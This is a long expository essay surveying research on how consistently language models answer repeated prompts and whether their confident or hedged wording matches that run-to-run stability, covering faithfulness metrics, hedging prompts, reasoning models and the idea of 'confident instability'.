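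The spread matters most when answers fall into two groups. Suppose five runs give a merger a 20% chance of closing and five give it 80%. The average is 50%, the same as if all ten runs had said 50%. For someone who must forecast immediately, 50% is still a reasonable choice, because its Brier score will be 0.25, while a randomly chosen run would score 0.34 on average.

But the two groups of forecasts may rest on different assumptions, such as whether a regulator has already approved the deal. Checking that fact could justify a forecast of 20% or 80%, but someone who saw only the average would not know to check it. The most successful method in the study by Alur and colleagues searched for evidence on the points where runs differed.

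Averaging answers across runs can make a decision worse. If half the runs advise a company to open a full-size factory abroad and the other half advise it to stay out, the average is a half-size factory, which no run recommended and which may lose money whichever advice was right.

A majority vote avoids such compromises but doesn't show how close the result was. If a model recommends supplier A in 80% of runs, two separate votes of 11 runs will disagree about 2% of the time, compared with 32% for two single runs. If it recommends A in 55% of runs, two votes will disagree about 46% of the time, slightly less than the 50% for single runs. A company should therefore report the vote count along with the winner, as with the first item on a recommendation list.

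## Stated conviction and the stability behind it

Someone who asks a question once can't see how often the model would repeat its answer, so the wording is the only sign of how stable that answer is, and it can mislead. In the shopping audit described earlier, ChatGPT's product lists changed the most between runs, but it stated its own preference far more often than the other services.

Stated conviction is how sure an answer sounds. A model can express it as a number, such as "I am 90% sure", or through wording that ranges from "certainly" to "possibly". Numbers are easy to compare with other measurements, but wording must be scored first.

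### Scoring the wording

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim from the answer alone. They had a language model judge this probability. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used a similar judge and showed it examples with scores based on human ratings. "The answer is 100" scores 1.0, a statement that someone was "probably" born in a certain town scores 0.69, and a statement that the odds are "about even" scores 0.51.

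Not all of the examples are sound. One says there is little chance that anyone other than a certain novelist directed a film. It scores 0.13, although a reader would conclude that the novelist almost certainly directed it. The score seems to reflect the phrase "little chance" rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

Judges have improved, at least on short answers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added hedges to short answers and compared the judges' scores with human ratings of the same hedges. Scores from the 2024 method correlated with the human ratings at 0.21, and scores from the paper's own method at 0.67. Gani and colleagues reached 0.88 with a newer judge, but only 0.63 on longer texts, which are closer to written advice.

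### Calibration and faithful calibration

Calibration compares stated conviction with the truth. Among all the answers a model gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Faithful calibration compares a model's stated conviction with its intrinsic confidence, the share of repeated runs that do not contradict the answer. It does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If a model forecasts rain in all 20 runs on each of many similar days, its intrinsic confidence is 100%, even if it rains on only 70% of those days.

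| Wording in every run | Decisiveness | Forecasts that come true | Intrinsic confidence | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will probably rain" | 0.7 | 70% | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| "It will certainly rain" | 1.0 | 70% | 1.0 | No | Yes |

The first model's answer is right about the weather, but its hedge suggests that another run might give a different answer, and none does. The second model would give the same answer again, as its confident wording suggests, but that wording overstates how certain the rain is.

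Judging calibration requires many answers with known outcomes, but a user can check the faithfulness of a single recommendation, like its noise, just by rerunning the prompt.

The table also shows a problem with applying faithful calibration to forecasts. A good forecaster should hedge about an uncertain event even if its forecast never changes. Yona and colleagues avoid this problem by using factual questions with a single correct answer. A forecasting model would have to state the probability of the event and the stability of its estimate separately, as in "There is a 70% chance of rain, and I would give about the same figure if you asked again."

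### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues split an answer into claims and take the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence for each. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap. For an answer $R$ with $n$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

Suppose a model writes "Supplier A is clearly the better choice", which has a decisiveness of 0.95. In 20 reruns it recommends supplier B ten times, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.5. The gap between the two values is 0.45, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.55. If the model had written that A was slightly ahead, with a decisiveness of 0.55, the faithfulness score would have been 0.95.

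Excessive hedging also lowers the score. If the first answer adds that A "may or may not" deliver faster (decisiveness 0.5), and 90% of the reruns are compatible with faster delivery, the second gap is 0.4. The average gap is then 0.425 and the score is 0.575. The score doesn't show that one claim was too decisive and the other too hedged.

The result also depends on what counts as disagreement. Yona and colleagues count only reruns that contradict a claim, while Liu and colleagues ask whether each rerun supports it. Suppose 12 of 20 reruns name billing errors as a main complaint, four deny it and four don't mention billing. The first rule gives an intrinsic confidence of 0.8, and the second gives 0.6 if the judge treats silence as a lack of support. The choice matters a great deal for lists, where runs often differ by leaving items out.

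### Why the dataset score averages within confidence levels

A plain average of the faithfulness scores would reward a model for being asked easy questions. If a model always sounds certain, its faithfulness on each answer equals its intrinsic confidence in that answer. It would score 0.95 on easy questions where its intrinsic confidence averages 0.95, but 0.60 on harder questions where that average is 0.60, even though it sounds equally certain on both.

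Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten levels of intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and average the faithfulness within each level. They then weight the ten averages equally, so low-confidence answers count as much as high-confidence ones even when they are rare. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest level, 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall.

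The literature often treats 0.5 as the score for any wording unrelated to confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), for example, gives it as the baseline for random or constant expressed confidence. The formula doesn't bear this out. If a model uses the same decisiveness $c$ in every answer, its expected cMFG is

$$1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}$$

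| Wording in every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Very likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model whose decisiveness was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A model can also score well above 0.5 by hedging every answer to the same degree, even though the user then can't tell from the hedging which answers are stable. A high cMFG is good evidence of faithfulness only if decisiveness also rises and falls with intrinsic confidence.

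### Prompting models to hedge

In the first tests, five GPT and Gemini models from 2023 and 2024 answered short factual questions without hedging at all. Their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised it to at most 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one dataset. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. The models hedged some answers they would have repeated if asked again, and firmly stated some they would have changed.

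Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, it was between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

Their own method, MetaFaith, uses a prompt that describes the model as highly aware of its internal uncertainty. The most effective version adds a list of hedges with the probability that people attach to each. On a set of questions about obscure facts, it raised GPT-4o mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. The list alone raised GPT-4o mini's score to 0.69, about two thirds of the full gain. Human judges preferred answers produced with MetaFaith to those from a simple request for hedging 83% of the time.

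These gains may be smaller than they look, because a model that said "about even" in every answer would also score 0.75. With the simpler prompts, average decisiveness and average confidence were only weakly correlated across datasets for most models. The judges' preference is encouraging, but people who read one answer can't tell whether its hedging matches how much the answer changes across reruns.

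Liu and colleagues also found that some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made wording less faithful. For GPT-4o mini on the obscure facts, one method reduced cMFG from 0.57 to 0.13 and another to 0.21. A third, temperature scaling, raised the score in eight of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five.

The largest drops probably reflect the measure as well as the models. Gani and colleagues point out that cMFG becomes unreliable when some confidence levels contain few or no answers. If a perfectly faithful model's confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1, six of the ten levels would be empty, and counting them as zero would give it a score of 0.4. For answers with a single claim, even the worst wording would score at least 0.2 if all ten levels were filled, so wording alone can't easily explain a score of 0.13.

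### Whether models have a vocabulary of their own

The judge scores a hedge as people would understand it. But a model might use "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence is 0.85, and a user who learned this could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across the sentences containing that phrase.

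The phrases' meanings shifted between subjects. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average confidence to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the typical error was 0.11 for sentences from the same dataset and 0.26 for sentences from a different one. For GPT-5 and several other models, the same phrase tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" could therefore mean something different in an answer about an easy subject than in one about a hard subject.

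Different phrases also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' averages was typically 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a mean of 0.80, that would be about 0.13 and 0.06. Larger models used phrases more consistently across subjects, but with smaller differences between phrases. This clustering could partly reflect high confidence in most answers, although Liu and Cohan found that confidence usually spanned the full range from 0 to 1.

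With many models, a user can learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but little from which hedge it is. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the rankings of the phrases from different datasets was 0.88 when the absence of a hedge counted as one of the phrases, and 0.27 when it didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39, though for the small Qwen3-1.7B the correlation hardly changed.

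A prompt like MetaFaith's made the phrases even harder to tell apart in all four models Liu and Cohan tested it on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of the averages fell from 29% of their mean to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such prompts work partly by making models hedge more, rather than choose better hedges.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models might be expected to know their own uncertainty better, since they can explore alternatives before they answer. Gani and colleagues tested seven open models, most of them trained to reason, on five datasets of mathematics, science, law, expert questions and stories that require several steps of inference. They scored each step of the reasoning text, not just the final answer, and estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways:

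- The first uses the model's hidden states and token probabilities, and carries some confidence over from earlier steps.
- The second measures how far the most probable next tokens stand out from the alternatives.
- The third generates ten new continuations from the same point in the reasoning and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

The three methods often gave different results for the same text. For QwQ-32B on the stories, average confidence was 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81 under the three methods, while average decisiveness was 0.54. The methods also ranked the two main models differently on faithfulness. A distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher under the first two, and QwQ-32B scored slightly higher under the third.

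Part of the disagreement comes from scale. The second method divides its raw score by 8 and caps the result at 1, so a raw score of 6.4 becomes 0.8. Dividing by 10 would make it 0.64 and change the gaps between confidence and decisiveness, even though the model's behavior was the same. Gani and colleagues chose 8 based on the range of scores in early experiments.

The third method measures something narrower than rerunning the question would. All ten continuations start from the reasoning already written, including the run's opening argument, while a fresh run might open with a different argument. The method can therefore report high confidence in a step that few fresh runs would reach.

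Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long chains of reasoning to isolate the effect of that training. The table shows the results on graduate-level science questions, with confidence measured by the first method.

| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness (revised cMFG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| With reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
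| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| With reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning-trained models hesitated and corrected themselves more in their reasoning, but their internal confidence did not fall. Their wording became too cautious, which is the opposite of confident instability. This comparison did not use resampling, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training changed how stable the answers were between runs. Prompts that had helped ordinary models match their wording to their confidence, including one from MetaFaith, barely changed the average faithfulness score of reasoning models.

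The last column uses a revised measure that averages only over the range of confidence a model shows. This solves the problem of empty levels but removes the old baseline, in which a model that always sounded certain scored 0.5. If a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1, sounding certain every time now scores 0.8. The reasoning models' scores, mostly between 0.64 and 0.78, therefore can't be read as an improvement on the 0.5 to 0.6 typical of earlier studies.

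*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It compares models' stated confidence in their answers with whether those answers were correct. Reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, even on factual questions where their accuracy was similar. The paper attributes this to habits such as checking an answer and considering alternatives, which let a model adjust its confidence as it reasons.

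The two findings are compatible. One compares a model's final statement of confidence with the truth, and the other compares the tone of each reasoning step with internal signals. A model could write "wait, that may be wrong" a dozen times, settle its doubts, and then correctly report that it is 90% sure. The finding about final statements is more relevant to someone who reads only the final answer, but it doesn't show that another run would give the same answer.

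### What "I am confident" should mean

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They limit the proposal to factual questions with clear answers, leaving out contested claims and long texts.

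They start by distinguishing calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that states the same confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find the errors. In published tests on factual questions, confidence signals usually had an AUROC (the measure used earlier for semantic entropy) of 0.70 to 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%.

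Hedging avoids this loss of correct answers. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it must avoid errors, it has to withhold all 100. If it can say "I think, but I'm not sure", it can give all 100 and warn the user about each one. Yona, Geva and Matias would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states without such a warning. They argue that a model can avoid these unhedged errors because it needs only to report its internal state, not to know whether that state matches the world.

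They answer three objections. The first is that work on hedging will draw effort away from making models more accurate. They reply that the two goals complement each other and that developers already have strong incentives to improve accuracy. They accept that a model would still make "honest mistakes", errors that it states confidently and would repeat. This is a large concession, since such errors were no rarer in the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested.

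The second objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, and that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without weakening the whole answer. This reply works less well for advice. A person choosing between two suppliers wants one main conclusion, and that conclusion may itself need a hedge.

The third objection is that models may already represent the truth internally, so researchers should look for better ways to read it. Yona, Geva and Matias support this search but doubt that a single representation covers every obscure fact. They argue that confidence signals are available now, and they cite the findings on reasoning models as evidence that models can express them.

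A harder problem is that the proposal uses decisiveness, the probability that a reader gives to a claim being true, to report how likely the model is to repeat the claim. If a model gives an outdated benefit rate in all 20 runs with the words "I am certain", its faithfulness score is 1, but the reader believes a false figure. The proposal would work as intended only if users learned that "confident" describes how consistent the model is, not whether its claim is true.

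For recommendations, a model would also need to explain why it is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias list this as an open problem, because an ambiguous question calls for a different hedge than a gap in knowledge does. If some runs recommend one pair of headphones and others recommend an equally good pair, "either would suit you" is more useful than "I might be wrong".

### How readers respond to confident wording

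People judge an answer's reliability by more than its hedges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This especially matters for open-ended judgments, which usually come with several paragraphs of reasons. Two runs could recommend different suppliers, and each explanation could persuade the person who read it.

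The same study also tested changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. This brought users' confidence closer to the model's and made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But readers don't all understand a hedge in the same way, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a sentence's confidence as a range of possible interpretations instead of a single number. "Probably" might mean about 70% to everyone, or 50% to half of readers and 90% to the other half. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, readers would act very differently from one another on the same advice. The paper used language models as stand-ins for readers, so the spread among human readers may be different.

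Yeh and colleagues built a system that adjusts confidence to match past accuracy, finds hedges with a suitable range of interpretations, and rewrites the answer with them. The system improved calibration by up to 58%. The paper also reports gains in "faithfulness", but it uses the word for how well the expressed confidence matches the true outcome, not how well it matches the results of reruns. The adjustment needs questions with known answers, which are hard to find for recommendations.

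### Training models to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They sample a model's answers to each prompt, measure how consistent they are, add a matching hedge such as "possibly" or "likely", and fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. In tests on factual questions, the method worked with several ways of sampling answers, with different sets of hedges, and with numbers in place of verbal hedges.

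The training is meant to change the model's wording without changing how often it gives each answer. A model that recommends supplier A in 60% of runs and supplier B in 40% should still do so afterwards. But a user who happens to get B would now read that B is "possibly" the better choice, instead of a firm recommendation, and so would have a reason to ask again.

Keeping the hedges accurate is difficult because the training examples are fixed while the model keeps changing. A model may hedge a fact it has since learned, or firmly state an answer it no longer gives consistently. Yona, Geva and Matias call this the bootstrapping paradox. They also cite evidence that later training stages, which teach a model to follow instructions, tend to make it overconfident and could erase the signal the hedges are meant to reflect.

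A model could also learn to imitate careful hedging without using its own uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. This could look faithful on an ordinary test, because models are often inconsistent about obscure subjects. To detect it, a tester would need questions about obscure subjects that the model answers the same way every time, and questions about familiar subjects on which its answers vary.

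## Whether high variance with high conviction is a separate failure

Confident instability (high run-to-run variance with high stated conviction) could be a separate failure or just a new name for ordinary error. There are two arguments for treating it separately. The first is that conflicting answers must include errors, even when nobody knows the truth. The second is that a confident tone discourages people from looking for those errors.

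### Four combinations of stability and tone

Suppose a homeowner asks a model whether to replace an old roof before selling the house. The table shows four ways ten runs might turn out.

| | Sure | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | All ten: "Definitely replace it first" | All ten: "Replacing it first is probably better" |
| Unstable | Five: "Definitely replace it first"; five: "Definitely sell the house as it is" | Five: "Replacing it first is probably better"; five: "Selling the house as it is is probably better" |

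A homeowner who asks once sees only one answer. "Definitely replace it first" could come from either case in the left column, so the homeowner can tell whether the answer is sure or hedged, but not whether it is stable across runs. The homeowner also can't tell from the answer whether the advice is good in any of the four cases.

The two mismatches have different costs. If the model hedges advice it would repeat in every run, the homeowner may pay for a second opinion that changes nothing. If it sounds sure of advice it gives in only half its runs, the homeowner may pay for a new roof because of a random draw.

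Some outputs leave no room for a hedge. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score 572 CVs against job descriptions in seven identical runs. They averaged the scores to find the five best candidates in each pool of 41 to 65, then checked how many of the five were missing from the top five in a single run. On average, 18% were missing with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with the smaller GPT-6 Luna, partly because candidates often tied for fifth place. A recruiter who ran the model once would see five names and no sign that one of them might change in another run.

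### Counting errors without an answer key

Suppose a company asks a model which supplier has the lowest total cost. Over many runs, the model names supplier A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If A is the cheapest, 40% of the runs are wrong. If B is, 70% are wrong, and if the answer is a supplier that the model never named, they all are. A randomly chosen run is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time, whatever the truth. With $s_a$ for the share of runs that give answer $a$,

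$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge 1 - \max_a s_a$$

If the model also states 95% confidence in every run, its confidence exceeds its accuracy on this question by at least 35 percentage points. The company can calculate this gap before anyone adds up the costs.

Two runs per question are enough to give a weak lower bound on the error rate. When two runs contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the error rate over many questions is at least half the disagreement rate. If a model contradicts itself on 20% of questions, at least 10% of its answers are wrong.

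The argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: the answers exclude each other, the runs answer the same question, and the 60% is the model's true frequency.

Confident wording can make otherwise compatible answers contradict each other. Ten runs that each recommend a different good restaurant can all be correct. But if each recommendation is for the single best restaurant in town, at most one can be right, and none is if two restaurants tie for best.

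Runs that name different restaurants as "the best" may be using different criteria. If the user never said what mattered, one run might judge by food and another by value for money, and both could be right by their own standard. The fault is then that the model neither asked which criterion to use nor stated the one it chose. Similarly, two lists of the "top three complaints" in customer feedback contradict each other only if they divide the complaints into the same categories.

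Legal questions are harder to classify. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found no unsound analysis in pairs of opposite verdicts, possibly because the law supported either result. If so, neither verdict is a plain mistake, but a run that presents its verdict as the only possible one still misstates the law.

The question can also change unintentionally. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in styles typical of different ages, levels of education and social backgrounds, while keeping the facts. Three systems, two of them older OpenAI models, then decided whether each complaint deserved money. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. If each complaint had only one right decision, at least 1.3% to 3.2% of the decisions were wrong. However, one auditing model flagged 3.3%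 of the rewrites as having changed a fact that could affect the decision, and another flagged 11.7%. Priest still found instability among the rewrites that neither model flagged, so changed facts cannot explain all of it.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the true frequency. If A appears in six of ten runs, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the minimum error rate could be from 12% to 74%. If A appears in 60 of 100 runs, the range for the minimum narrows to about 30% to 50%.

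Probability forecasts have to be handled differently, because forecasts of 60% and 70% can both be reasonable. Their variance serves the same purpose, because the average Brier score can't be lower than that variance, whatever the outcome. This follows from the earlier split of the score.

When its premises hold, the argument proves that a model makes errors, but it can greatly understate how many. In the triage study by Janiszewski and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave its most common urgency rating for each case in 94.6% of runs on average, which implies an error rate of at least 5.4%. The actual rate was 34.2%, because the model repeated most of its mistakes in every run.

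### Why a confident tone makes instability harder to find

Users can often find other kinds of error by checking the answer, for example by redoing a sum or looking up a benefit rate on a government website. They can't detect instability from a single answer. The simplest way to find it is to ask again, and a confident tone gives them little reason to do so.

Suppose a model recommends each of two options half the time, and users ask again after 60% of hedged answers but only 5% of confident ones. Half of the second answers would differ from the first, so users would discover the split after 30% of hedged answers and 2.5% of confident ones. These rates are invented, but users would discover the split less often after confident answers whenever they asked again less often.

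This problem is specific to unstable answers. If a model's answers vary, a second run may reveal that they are unreliable, but a confident tone makes users less likely to ask again. If the model confidently repeats the same false answer in every run, asking again only seems to confirm it.

Yona and colleagues proposed in 2026 that "I am confident" should mean that the model would repeat its answer. They argue that stated doubt invites people to verify an answer, look for other sources or use their own judgment. They add that a web-searching agent that can't recognize its own uncertainty doesn't know when to look something up, so it may skip a search that would have settled the question. Gani and colleagues point out that users of reasoning models often take a long chain of reasoning as evidence of careful deliberation. After reading two pages of reasoning, a user may see even less need for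 a second run.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption about how often people ask again. An earlier study found that longer explanations make users more confident, but that doesn't show how often they repeat a question. The closest research, on equally accurate models that give the same person different predictions, has a similar gap. It generally doesn't test whether these differences affect the decisions of people who use the models, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions. An admissions officer who reads the whole application might overrule a wrong score, or might never notice it.

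The argument also depends on how people use a model. A company whose software runs every question ten times and reports the split doesn't need the model's tone as a warning that answers vary. Most chatbot users ask only once, and for them the argument is persuasive, although estimating the size of the effect would require measuring how often they check.

### Whether it is only overconfidence

A critic could accept both arguments and still see no need for a new category. If a model sounds surer than its accuracy justifies, it is overconfident, and an ordinary calibration test will show this.

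The critic can also explain how the instability produces the overconfidence. Suppose a model forecasts many events of a kind that happen 70% of the time. On each run its forecast is 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its average forecast is correct at 0.7. But the events it forecasts at 0.9 still happen only 70% of the time, so those forecasts are overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the forecasts of 0.5 are underconfident by the same amount. Noise alone produces both errors, without any general tendency to exaggerate. The model's expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as always forecasting 0.5, while the average forecast would score 0.21.

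Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, described this effect in people. Some earlier research had found people underconfident, and some had found them overconfident. Erev et al. reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on how they analysed it. They reproduced the pattern with a model in which each estimate is a true judgment plus random error.

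The results differ because researchers group the estimates differently. If they collect all the estimates of 0.9, many of them are too high because of error, so the events happen less than 90% of the time. If they instead collect events whose true probability is 0.95, error can push the estimates down a long way but up by at most 0.05. The average estimate therefore tends to fall below 0.95, which looks like underconfidence.

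Not everyone accepts that this kind of noise counts as overconfidence. Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence as an effect of random error seem to use the word for something different from what psychologists set out to explain. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) later separated three meanings: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too precise in one's beliefs. Confident instability is closest to excessive precision, as when a model gives a range of 68% to 72% in one run but its other runs produce anything from 50% to 90%.

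The critic's account works for the 0.9 and 0.5 forecasts, but a forecaster can be both unstable and perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model forecasts 100 mergers. Each merger has a report from the regulator and another from the shareholders, and either report can be favourable or unfavourable. The model finds only one report in each run.

| Regulator's report | Shareholders' report | Mergers | Share that close |
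|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 25 | 100% |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 25 | 50% |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 25 | 50% |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 25 | 0% |

Of the 50 mergers with a favourable report from the regulator, 37.5 close on average, or 75%. The same is true of the shareholders' reports. A run should forecast a 75% chance of closing if it finds a favourable report and 25% if it finds an unfavourable one. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but for half of the mergers, the forecast is 75% or 25% depending on which report the search happens to find.

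This model would pass a calibration test, but the user gets no warning that another run that found the other report might give a forecast 50 points away. Averaging two runs that read different reports would improve the expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.156, and reading both reports together would improve it to 0.125. So the instability reduces accuracy, even though no individual run is overconfident given what it found.

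The critic's account also fails when no outcome shows which answer was right. If a company follows a recommendation to choose supplier A, it will never learn how supplier B would have performed. Some moral questions may have no outcome that could settle them. Nobody can test calibration in these cases, but the company can still rerun the question and may find that the model chooses B in half of its runs.

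A model can also be overconfident but completely stable, like the one in the earlier example that always said it would certainly rain. The two failures therefore overlap, and noise can cause overconfidence, but each can occur without the other. This supports Gani and colleagues' view that matching a model's wording to its intrinsic confidence is a separate reliability target.

### When variety is welcome

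People often want a model's answers to vary. Someone looking for a slogan or a story idea would be disappointed to get the same one every time, so reducing run-to-run variance could make models worse at such tasks.

There is evidence that models are already too repetitive. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They scored the similarity of the responses with the method Bagal and colleagues used to match theme names, where the maximum is 1. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the same family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and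 wealth.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two responses with different ideas would score. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, two responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Part of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, though some repetition remains. Neither study has a human baseline, and people also often compare time to a river.

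Even with high similarity of this kind, a model could repeat its style and reasons while changing its conclusion. "Choose supplier A, because reliable delivery matters most" and "Choose supplier B, because reliable delivery matters most" are almost the same text but recommend different suppliers. The results of Jiang and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that recommendations are stable.

The wish for variety doesn't justify a model's confidence in answers that change from run to run. A model can suggest a different slogan in each of ten runs without causing trouble, but it misleads users if it calls each one clearly the strongest. It can also offer several options in one answer, which shows the reader that there are alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 132 of the 750 responses offered several.

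Users who want more variety can also ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Stable answers are easy to produce

A developer could remove run-to-run variance without improving the model. For example, the service could save its first answer to each question and return it whenever someone asked again. That answer would be stable, but it might be wrong.

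*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about its measure of agreement between models, which can be perfect when every prediction is false. In the hiring audit, Laya, an open model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave each CV the same score in all seven runs. But when Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a demographic detail to the CV of a top-five candidate, the candidate dropped out of the top five 12% to 24% of the time, depending on the detail. Laya would have had a perfect result on a test that only repeated the original CVs.

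Caching can make the problem worse. In the supplier example, the saved answer would still have at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because it would be a random draw from the same distribution. But every customer would receive that same answer, so no one could discover the split by asking again. The model's confident tone would also match the consistency of its answers, so a test of faithful calibration that only reran the prompt would not detect the problem.

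The objection is right that low variance should not be a goal by itself, but it doesn't show that high variance is harmless. A tester can detect simple caching by rewording the question, since the saved answer would no longer match the new wording. A developer can also correct a mismatch between tone and stability without making the answers steadier, by having the model present the choice as close.

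### Human judges are noisy too

It may also be unfair to single out models for criticism, since the insurance underwriters in the noise audit set prices that differed by a median of 55% and presumably sounded sure of them. If a model is less noisy than the people it replaces, and no more biased, an insurer gains by using it even when its confident answers sometimes change between runs.

This is correct as advice about whether to adopt a model. The insurer should give the same cases to both and compare their errors. But the fault isn't harmless just because people share it, and *Noise* argues that it is costly.

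People also have habits for dealing with human disagreement. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can see another doctor, because people know that doctors differ. Someone who uses a chatbot may assume it has a settled view and not realize that a new conversation could produce the opposite advice. A second run usually takes seconds, while a second opinion from a person can take weeks to arrange, so it is harder to justify leaving a model's noise unexamined.

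### A fixed rule or a lottery

Caching makes one randomly chosen answer permanent. Whether this is better than choosing at random each time is an old question about arbitrary decisions, and researchers have debated it for simpler prediction models.

Cooper and colleagues trained 100 models on random resamples of COMPAS, a dataset on which offenders reoffend. All 100 models gave the same prediction for one person, but they were evenly divided on another. If an authority uses just one of these models, the second person will get the same prediction every time, but that prediction depends on which model the authority picked. Testing only one model would not reveal this. With a more complex type of model, the predictions for nearly a quarter of the people in the data were close to evenly divided. Similarly, a language model with a fixed seed gives a repeatable answer, but the answer depends on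 the seed.

A fixed rule has practical advantages. People can predict it, identical applicants get the same result, and auditors can detect smaller biases. In the hiring audit, Jev's scores barely changed between runs, so Ul Haq and colleagues could detect that Asian names lowered scores by 0.11 points out of 100 compared with White names. They found no significant effects for GPT-6 Luna, but its scores varied about eight times as much between runs, which could have hidden a bias of that size.

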